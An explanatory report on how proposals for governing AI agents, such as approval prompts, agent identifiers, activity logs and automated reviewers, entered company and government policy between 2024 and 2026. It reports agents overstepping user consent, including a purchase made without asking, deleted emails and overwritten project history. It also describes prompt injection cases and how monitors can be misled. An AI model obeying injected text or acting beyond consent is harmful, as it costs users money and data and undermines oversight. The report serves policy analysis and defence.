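# How research proposals for governing AI agents entered government and company policy, 2024 to 2026

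## The proposals, and how their path into policy can be traced

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Since late 2023, researchers and AI developers have published proposals for keeping such systems under control. The proposals include human approval before risky actions, identifiers that link an agent to a responsible person, stored records of what the agent did, and reliable ways to switch it off. Between 2024 and 2026, similar measures appeared in company policies, government guidance, draft standards and law. It is often hard to establish whether companies and officials took these measures from the research or arrived at them another way.

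Most current agents combine a language model with software, called scaffolding, that gives the model its tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions". Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023. What they call "agenticness" rises with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the surroundings, the system's ability to cope with surprises and the extent to which it works without supervision. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, uses "agentic AI" more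 narrowly, for systems of several coordinated agents. The choice of definition matters when it is written into a rule, because a company's lone purchasing agent fits NIST's wording but might escape a rule that follows the OECD's.

### A purchasing agent and a false invoice

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming email, matches each invoice to an order and pays through a link to the company's bank. A fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with a new account number and a claim in small type that the finance director has already confirmed the change. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. It works when the model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

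The agent transferred €40,000 by mistake. If the company had instead asked a chatbot whether the invoice looked genuine, the same sentence might have misled it, but it would only have given a clerk a wrong answer, and the clerk could still have called the supplier.

An agent could also repeat a mistaken purchase many times within hours. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) stress that without a human in the loop, an agent can take many consequential actions before anyone notices. Getting the money back then depends on the bank, and the parties involved can easily blame one another. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the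 power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Their white paper argues that at least one person or company must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

A log alone does not solve the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a case similar to the invoice case. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. Every step runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

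### Three founding texts

The OpenAI white paper was the earliest of three texts that set out most of the measures at issue. It proposes seven practices:

1. Evaluating suitability: the deployer or user tests the agent under conditions close to real use before trusting it with the task.
2. Constraining actions and requiring approval: some actions are off limits, and others, such as a large irreversible payment, wait for a person.
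3. Setting default behaviour: where instructions run out, the agent takes the least disruptive course or asks.
4. Making activity legible: the user can see a ledger of the agent's actions and, where possible, its reasoning.
5. Automatic monitoring: a second AI system checks the first one's reasoning and actions.
6. Attributability: an identifier leads from the agent to someone who can answer for it.
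7. Interruptibility: the user can always halt the agent, along with any sub-agents it has started.

Testing matters partly because rare errors compound over long sequences. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, with independent errors, completes a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time. Shavit and colleagues list weaknesses in the other practices. People who must approve too many actions may become a "rubber stamp". A malicious instruction that hijacks the main agent may also hijack its monitor, and in the invoice case the same sentence could hijack both. The white paper lists open questions for every practice and takes no firm view on how society should assign accountability. It also omits methods for protecting agents from hijacking, which matters when cyber-security agencies later issue similar guidance.

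*Visibility into AI Agents* addressed a different problem: nobody outside a deployer knows where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Chan and colleagues assessed three remedies. Agent identifiers show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, in stronger versions, which one. An attached "agent card" can list the agent's user, developer and permissions. Real-time monitoring flags or pauses suspicious behaviour, and can work without storing any data. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events. In the manufacturer's case, the bank could see from an identifier that software had ordered the transfer, monitoring could hold a payment to an unfamiliar account, and investigators could use the log to trace the transfer to the fraudster's email.

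These remedies reduce privacy, since a full record of what an agent did for someone comes close to a record of that person's life. They also work best when a company runs the agent as a service, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware can bypass that company. For such reasons, the 2024 paper called for more study of the measures rather than immediate adoption.

A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted attention from the agent to its surroundings in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compared this to road safety, where training changes the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras shape what any driver can do. They grouped nine tools under three functions.

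| Function | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Ties an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Distinguish one running agent from another and can carry its certificates |
| Shaping interactions | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to a service apart from other traffic |
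| Shaping interactions | Oversight layers | Detect when an agent needs intervention and let someone step in |
| Shaping interactions | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents common rules and systems for exchanging messages |
| Shaping interactions | Commitment devices | Hold agents to agreements, as escrow does for people |
| Detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting | Gathers reports of harmful events, including reports from agents, and handles them |
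| Detecting and remedying harm | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions |

Some of these tools help a company even if no other company has adopted them. The manufacturer can add an approval step to its payment software whatever its competitors do, but an agent ID is useless until banks and suppliers can recognise it. This is a reason to expect approval steps to spread sooner than identifiers, whether or not research has any influence.

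The three texts also have overlapping contributors. Four people worked on both of the later papers, and the OpenAI white paper's acknowledgments include Seth Lazar and Gillian Hadfield, who became senior authors on the 2025 paper. An official who found the same idea in all three texts therefore did not have three independent endorsements of it.

### Older roots

The papers acknowledge that much of what they propose predates AI agents. Shavit and colleagues call human authorisation "a standard way" to limit serious failures and note that many of their practices were already in use in some form. In 2024 Chan and colleagues described activity logs as common practice in many fields. The 2025 paper cites number plates as a precedent for identity binding, website certificates for certification, account freezes for oversight layers, and the reversal of fraudulent bank transactions for rollbacks.

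Human oversight had a place in data protection law well before 2023. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The article protects a loan applicant from a bank's algorithm, but it would not help a manufacturer whose own software paid a fraudster. The newer idea also relies on human intervention, but its purpose is largely different.

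The EU AI Act came closer. The European Commission's draft of April 2021, published more than two and a half years before OpenAI's white paper, required high-risk systems to log events automatically and to allow human oversight, including through a stop button or similar means of interruption.

Some precedents in computer security are older still. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the permissions the job needs. Its glossary defines a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. It defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. These two definitions contain attribution and human approval in outline. In 1983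 the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, added a requirement for audit records that could trace security-relevant actions to the responsible party.

The agent papers adapted these older ideas to software that can start copies of itself and interact with unfamiliar parties. Some of their proposals are more distinctive, such as identifiers for a single running instance, or incident reports that agents file about other agents. But a policy's resemblance to a proposal does not prove that the proposal influenced it. A 2026 guideline that companies should have a person approve large payments could come from OpenAI's white paper, European law, 1970s security engineering, or an ordinary accounting rule that requires two signatures.

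### Five levels of uptake

How far an idea has moved into policy depends partly on the kind of document it appears in. A request for information lets an agency collect facts and views before it decides whether to act, and it binds nobody. A voluntary framework sets out what its publisher considers good practice, and organisations face no legal penalty for ignoring it. A technical standard specifies how to build, test or connect something so that different firms can do it the same way, and it becomes compulsory only when a law or contract requires it. A statute creates legal duties and can let regulators or courts punish breaches.

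One document can contribute to the next, as when NIST (2026) invited comments in February 2026 on agent security and on agent identity for a wider standards initiative. However, none of these documents directly controls what an agent does. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) examined 24 hand-picked papers, frameworks and standards and found that governance texts state obligations without specifying the point at which software should check them. The sample was small, but the gap is easy to recognise in practice. For example, a rule that payments above €10,000 need approval protects the manufacturer only if somebody builds that check into the payment tool.

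Five levels describe the uptake of a proposal: asked about, recommended, promised, required and enforced.

An idea is *asked about* when an agency includes it in a question. In its January 2026 request, for example, NIST asked how mature controls such as "approvals for consequential actions" were. This shows that officials knew of the idea, but it shows little about whether they liked it.

A proposal is *recommended* when official advice favours it. In guidance released on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners advise organisations to stop agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. They add that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval.

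A company has *promised* something when it commits to it in writing. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk from its models, though the framework is not specifically about agents. The framework also serves as the public summary that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, so a company's promise can be partly a response to regulation.

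The *required* level means a binding duty, such as the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees. Whether a text belongs here depends on whether an agency that ignored it would breach a duty, and whether anyone could hold the agency to account. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells government agencies that oversight of agents "must be maintained", either by a human who approves steps or by one who supervises from outside. That wording alone does not settle whether the addendum belongs at this level.

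Finally, a measure is *enforced* when an authority acts against someone who failed to comply. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders had no guaranteed way to obtain human intervention or contest the company's algorithmic decisions about them. The case is an example of enforcing human oversight, though it concerned automated management of workers rather than an AI agent.

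An idea can reach the levels out of order. European law, for example, required human review of some automated decisions years before NIST asked about approvals for agents. A high level also doesn't guarantee much substance, since a statute can require only a minimal version of something that voluntary guidance describes in detail.

### Evidence of influence

A proposal can only have shaped a text that came later, so dates are the first check. After that, the traces vary in strength.

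The strongest evidence is a direct citation attached to the idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda separate from the Singapore government's framework for agents, cites the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues when it calls for infrastructure "for identifying agents, shaping their interactions, and detecting and remedying their behaviour". These are the paper's three functions, in the same order. This is the best evidence of influence here, but it comes from a research agenda, which obliges nobody to act.

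Shared authors or advisers rank next as evidence, because a person can bring an idea into an institution without any document citing the paper. OpenAI introduced Shavit at one of its forum events as a member of its policy planning team, so the white paper's ideas could easily have reached the company's own policies. But the connection does not show that the paper shaped those policies, since a paper written inside a company may also describe what the company already meant to do.

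Consultation responses come third. NIST committed to posting the relevant comments on its January request, unredacted, in a public docket, so anyone can compare a researcher's submission with the eventual guidance. A match proves that officials had received the proposal, but it is weaker evidence that the guidance came from that submission when many respondents proposed the same thing. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs et al., 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that established cyber-security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, a view that can't be credited to any one respondent.

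Shared wording is weaker evidence than these, and its value depends on how unusual the words are. In its request, NIST asks about "rollbacks" of unwanted actions and about agents' dealings with "counterparties", and both terms appear throughout the 2025 infrastructure paper. But database engineers have rolled back transactions for decades, "counterparty" is a standard term in finance, and the request's footnotes cite only NIST's own publications. Several matching terms together are stronger evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) asked governments to support "visibility standards" for agents, including identifiers that show which developer is accountable and analysis of activity logs. The vocabulary and two of the three measures match those in *Visibility into AI Agents*, published nine months earlier. The later paper was still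 advice from researchers to governments rather than government policy.

Similarity is the weakest evidence that a proposal influenced policy, and there is little other evidence for the six agencies' guidance of May 2026. The guidance recommends human approval, extensive logging and verified agent identities, all of which the three founding papers discuss. Its reading list includes publications from the agencies themselves, standards bodies and security organisations, but none of the three papers. It focuses mainly on hijacked agents, a risk that OpenAI's white paper set aside. The guidance therefore more likely drew on security engineering than on the papers. The research may still have influenced it, because officials often use work that they do not cite, and the guidance credits "industry and academia" in general terms with developing ways to secure agents.

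## Human approval in developers' products and policies

In January 2025, thirteen months after its white paper proposed human approval, OpenAI released an agent that was meant to get the user's approval before placing an order. Anthropic, Google and Amazon built similar prompts into their own agents. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon offered ways to remove most of these prompts. One reason they gave was that people approved requests without properly reviewing them.

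In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed requiring human approval only for decisions too important to delegate if there was even a small chance of error. They wanted the person approving a request to have enough context to understand it, and they raised the possibility of minimum review times for costly actions so that people would not approve them without proper consideration. Deployers could also make agents "time out" at intervals until somebody reauthorised them. The white paper noted that an agent could get around such rules by emailing a person and persuading them to take an action it could not take itself. It did not specify which actions should always need approval, so product teams had to decide for themselves.

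### Agents that shop and send email

Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using websites, needed the user's approval before taking a "significant action". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* gives two examples, submitting an order and sending an email. Users took over the browser to enter passwords and card details, and Operator did not record what they typed. OpenAI trained Operator to recognize when to ask for approval. When it moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it trained that model on extra examples of when to confirm and when to refuse, according to the accompanying safety document (OpenAI, 2025).

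An agent trained to ask for approval can still fail to do so. Sherwood News reported that in one OpenAI test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. Safeguards cut that rate by about 90%, to roughly one task in a hundred. According to AARP, soon after the launch, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler. He had asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought them without checking with him.

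ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, kept the same approach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent's safeguards as an expansion of Operator's. OpenAI's help pages list confirmations for "high-impact actions" and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. According to AARP, the company also trained the agent to refuse bank transfers. Forbidding some actions and requiring a person's approval for others closely follows the second practice in the white paper.

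OpenAI launched its always-on personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 and gave users more say over what triggers a request for approval. In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI promises both permissions and a review of actions. Users define what a dot may do on its own and can set "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before the dot acts, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to *Getting started with your dot*.

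Approval rules are stricter for payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the real card details. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with something like a fingerprint or Face ID. This check is part of the payment process, so it doesn't depend on the model asking for approval. If Operator had paid through such a wallet, it could have filled Fowler's basket but not bought the eggs without approval. The rule may change, because OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time.

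OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that workplace agents need human approval by default for any action that can change data, but an agent's author can alter this default. An employee who uses a colleague's agent may therefore depend on the colleague's judgement about what is risky.

### Browser agents from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the user's browser, in August 2025. The agent asks before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and the user decides which websites it may use. An experimental autonomous mode removes many interruptions but keeps some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic's tests showed that an attacker could use prompt injection, as in the case of the false invoice, to get past a confirmation. A planted email claimed that messages in the inbox had to be deleted for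 security reasons, and an early version of the agent deleted them without asking.

In December 2025, Google described when its Chrome agent involves the user. The agent checks with the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before making a payment or sending a message, it either asks the user or leaves the final step to them. Google chose these triggers and added a second model, the "User Alignment Critic", which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web page's text, which makes it harder for a malicious page to hijack both models at once. The 2023 white paper had warned of that danger.

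### Coding agents and automated reviewers

Coding agents had to ask for approval far more often, since a single programming task can involve hundreds of small actions. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex ran in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to files and the internet, and needed permission only to act outside it. In Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, a user who wanted a failing test fixed had to approve running the tests, then the edit, then running the tests again (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

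All three companies let users switch the approval prompts off. Anthropic's setting was called "dangerously skip permissions", OpenAI's "Full Access" and Amazon's "trust-all-tools". Users could also write standing rules, and some wrote very broad ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with the word "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. The paper also describes a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections off.

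In 2026 each company added a middle option, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and also hides the files and web pages that might contain an attack. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

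In the case of the manufacturer's invoice agent, the sentence about the finance director could not fool a reviewer of this kind, because the reviewer would never read it. But for the same reason, the reviewer could not tell whether the new account number came from the company's supplier records or from the fraudster. It would have to rely on the user's original request, and it might treat "pay the invoices that match our orders" as sufficient permission.

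Anthropic supplies more than twenty blocking rules, which users can edit. Organisations can also add "hard denies" that apply even when their own users ask for the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, the reviewer would replace individual prompts by default for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. Administrators can still turn it off. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, although its published safety data came only from coding. Amazon was more cautious and left its reviewer off until the user turns it on.

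Organisations can choose to reserve some decisions for people. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file, stored with a company's code, that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve changes. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. For example, a bank could require two people to approve changes to its payment code and let Claude approve corrections to a manual.

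### Written policies

The developers' policies leave more to judgement than their products do. Anthropic's framework for safe and trustworthy agents, from August 2025, says people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. In its example, an agent reviewing a company's spending finds too many software subscriptions, and the company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancels any. The framework also lets users grant lasting permission for routine tasks they trust the agent to do.

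Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train Claude, the model should look for ways to keep working on long tasks, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. It can ask a question while it carries on, for example, or make choices that are easy to reverse. Stopping is most likely to be worth the lost time just before a destructive action. Claude has to recognise that moment itself, and the deleted emails show how a model can fail to do so.

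OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, puts more weight on prior agreement. Under the September 2025 edition, which OpenAI revised in October 2026, an agent should act within a scope agreed with the user. That scope can include when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. The agent should also control the side effects of its actions and tell the user about them. The manufacturer could agree in advance that its invoice agent will pause at any new account number, which is safer than relying on the model to recognize the number as suspicious.

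By April 2026 Anthropic had concluded in *Trustworthy Agents in Practice* that the model alone cannot secure an agent, and had called for shared infrastructure built on open standards, according to Kroehl's summary in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026). Kroehl's company builds this kind of infrastructure, so he has an interest in the point. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* made a similar argument a year earlier.

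All of these documents belong at the "promised" level. Outsiders can do little to check whether the agents live up to them, because developers publish so little about testing. The best survey is the AI Agent Index, a database that academic researchers compile mainly from public documents. Its 2025 edition, which came out in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents and codes each on 45 points, including how much autonomy it has, what controls its users get and how the developer tested it. For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found no sign of testing by a third party. By that count, one agent in six came with any safety results from its own developer. (The index counts agents, and some developers have more than one.)

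OpenAI is one of the more open developers. The AI Agent Index entry for its *ChatGPT Agent* lists outside tests of biological risk by the company SecureBio and a reward scheme for people who report flaws, but notes that OpenAI did not disclose the datasets behind its cyber-security tests. The biological tests measure what a model could help a malicious person do, so a buyer can't use them to find out how often the agent pays without asking.

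Two researchers, Kevin Wei and Noam Kolt, contributed to both the index and *Visibility into AI Agents*, one of the founding texts. This link does not involve any developer.

### What people do with the prompts

Approval fatigue means that people who see many similar requests stop examining them. Developers have published several figures relevant to it, nearly all from their own products. Two of the figures in the table come from other Anthropic publications. The one on experienced users' habits is from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), and the one on the sandbox is from an October 2025 engineering article.

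| What the developer measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that Claude Code users approve | 93%, later 97% | Anthropic and Anthropic give no sample or method |
| Prompts that Kiro users approve | 97.1% | Interactive command-line sessions in one week, from Giri and Raina |
| Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off | 25% | Interactive sessions; Anthropic gives no period |
| Kiro sessions that start with prompts off | 13.4% | The same one-week sample |
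| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for very experienced ones | Usage data, by number of past sessions |
| Prompts that a sandbox saves in Claude Code | 84% | Anthropic's internal use |
| Stops for human approval in Codex with an automated reviewer | About 200 times fewer | Comparison with manual approval, from Trębacz and colleagues |

The approval rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful person would approve 97 of them. Amazon's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, allowed roughly 97% of the actions it examined in a week of internal use, almost the same share that Kiro's users had approved. Although the two groups of actions differed, the similar rates show that the approval rate is a poor measure of attention.

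OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox in a sample of internal work from March 2026. This figure has a similar weakness, because OpenAI checked the reviewer against requests that users had already approved. It measures how rarely the reviewer would have rejected requests that users would allow, but not whether the users or the reviewer were right to approve them. The reviewer also accounts for only part of the reduction in prompts. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions described by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

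To measure attention directly, Anthropic tested 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. Each worked on a coding task, and partway through, one of the permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run whatever they chose. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

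The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, and both the testers and the reviewer allowed 110 others. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

These testers had less reason to care than most users because they were working in a test environment, with no code or customers of their own at risk. A programmer who looks after a company's live database might read more closely. But low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session, since the stakes were the same at the first prompt and the fiftieth. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it says that business customers who use the automated reviewer submit about 25% more code changes.

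Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing, but less conclusively. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. An AI model graded the severity. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

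The Anthropic research on autonomy found that experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. Such supervision can work for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It would not help the manufacturer much, because the money may be gone by the time anyone interrupts.

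### Whether approval is a formality

Critics can argue from these numbers that if people approve almost everything and miss most of what is dangerous, the prompt protects nobody and leaves a record that a human agreed. Shavit and colleagues noted that a person in the loop may serve purposes besides reliability, such as assigning liability. In the invoice case, a clerk who had clicked "approve" two hundred times that week could be blamed for a transfer he had no realistic chance of questioning.

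A common argument is that developers put approval prompts in the wrong places, and that people would take fewer, better prompts seriously. Anthropic has some evidence for this from Claude Code, whose users reject 3% of requests to run an individual command but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Users may well reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous, but either way they must have read it. The figure for individual commands doesn't establish that users read those requests.

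Reducing the number of prompts is probably not enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up. They were looking at a line of code, whose consequences can be hard to see at a glance. Nearly anyone can make a decision from a wallet screen that shows a dozen eggs, a price and a card. The white paper called for this kind of context in 2023. OpenAI's wallet only appeared in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether people read the screen before they touch the sensor.

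Automated reviewers also have weaknesses. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as consent. One user, for example, had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change but had never agreed to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch things the reviewer would let through. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

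That advice is close to the original idea, which was to have people approve a few important decisions. Coding agents that asked about every command took it far beyond that. Many users switched the prompts off or wrote rules that made them meaningless, and some complained publicly to Amazon that they were tired of approving every request. The companies had their own reasons to listen, since an agent that keeps stopping is less useful and harder to sell. The main loss was users' say over which actions count as serious. In coding, a model now often decides that, while OpenAI's wallet still requires the user to approve every purchase.

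Research probably influenced the companies' introduction of approval prompts more than their later decision to cut them back. OpenAI wrote both the white paper and Operator's rules, and the two closely resemble each other. For Anthropic, Google and Amazon, the only evidence of influence is similarity. The companies justified cutting back the prompts with their own usage data and customers' complaints, although the white paper had predicted "rubber stamp" approvals more than two years earlier.

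Developers could also revise their own promises quickly. Anthropic announced its new default for Claude Code on 7 August 2026 and began applying it a week later. But Singapore's framework for AI agents now recommends approval checkpoints, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Where rules like Article 14 apply, a developer cannot decide alone that an automated reviewer is good enough.

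## Singapore's framework for AI agents and similar guidance in Asia

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, while NIST was still asking companies how they secured their agents. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it on 22 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A press release from her ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, wrote the framework for organisations that build or buy agents.

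IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts, which cover limiting risks beforehand, human accountability, technical controls, and end-user responsibility. A longer version followed in May. Neither version cites OpenAI's white paper or the two papers by Chan and colleagues. Their footnotes cite newer research, security guidance, consultants' reports and companies' technical documentation.

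### Choosing the task and limiting the agent

IMDA first advises companies to decide whether an agent suits a task by estimating how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. The damage depends on how much error the work tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A failure becomes more likely with greater autonomy, a more complex task and more exposure to untrusted material.

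The manufacturer's invoice agent is risky on most of these factors because it handles money, reads email from strangers and makes payments that are hard to reverse. IMDA also suggests "taint tracing", which means following untrusted data through a system to see where it can end up. Here it would show that data from the fraudster's email can reach the payment tool directly.

OpenAI's white paper also began with suitability, but it proposed testing the agent under realistic conditions, whereas IMDA starts with a written assessment and leaves testing until later. IMDA's list of risk factors cites no research. For security, it refers readers to OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, and to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's draft addendum on agents, which Computer Weekly dates to October 2025.

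The framework next sets limits on the agent itself. The agent should have only the tools and data it needs, follow a set procedure where one exists, and run where the company can contain it and take it offline. The footnotes credit the accountancy firm PwC for minimal access, the ride-hailing company Grab for set procedures, and the consultancy McKinsey for containment. Minimal access is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, an old idea from security engineering that seems to have reached the framework through a PwC report.

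IMDA relied more directly on research for its levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defined five levels by the role left to the user. IMDA cites the paper and keeps four of them.

| User's role in Feng and colleagues | IMDA's version | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A clerk approves every step |
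| Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | A clerk approves each payment and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | None | The agent asks a clerk whether the supplier has changed banks |
| Approver | Agent operates, human approves | A clerk approves only payments above a set amount |
| Observer | Agent operates, human observes | Someone may audit the payments afterwards |

IMDA left out the level at which the agent leads the work but consults the user "for expertise and preferences", as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes it. IMDA's four levels differ mainly in how often the agent needs permission. The omission matters in the invoice case, where a clerk asked to approve €40,000 may just click. If the agent instead asked whether the supplier had changed banks, the clerk would have to know the answer or call to find out. IMDA also left out the paper's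 proposal for certificates that state how autonomously an agent may operate.

The "approver" level could also fail to stop the fraudulent €40,000 payment. IMDA's example of an action needing approval at this level is a payment above a predefined amount, so a company that set its threshold at €50,000 would let the payment through. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA lists payments of any size among the irreversible actions that may need approval.

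IMDA treats agent identity as part of limiting risk. Under the January version, each agent should have its own identity, which may need to be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The company should record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Users should not be able to give an agent permissions they do not have, so a clerk who cannot change supplier records could not authorise the invoice agent to change them.

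IMDA names two situations that existing identity systems handle badly: agents that act for several users with different permissions, and "recursive delegation", in which agents start sub-agents. It cites *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to online services. The paper has a section on each problem and uses the same unusual term, "recursive delegation". Together with the citation, this overlap is strong evidence that the paper influenced IMDA.

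The founding papers may have contributed indirectly here. South and Alan Chan, lead author on both later founding papers, had worked together on a January 2025 paper about delegating authority to agents. But IMDA's identifiers mainly help a company keep track of its own agents, whereas Chan's were also meant for outsiders such as the manufacturer's bank.

### Accountability and approval

The second dimension starts by dividing responsibility. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report problems. Contracts with suppliers should cover matters such as security and data protection. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one party to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. IMDA states that the deploying organisation remains accountable, but does not specify who should compensate a victim.

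On human approval, IMDA answers a question that the white paper left to product teams, namely which actions should wait for a person. It suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
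- anything the user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain price

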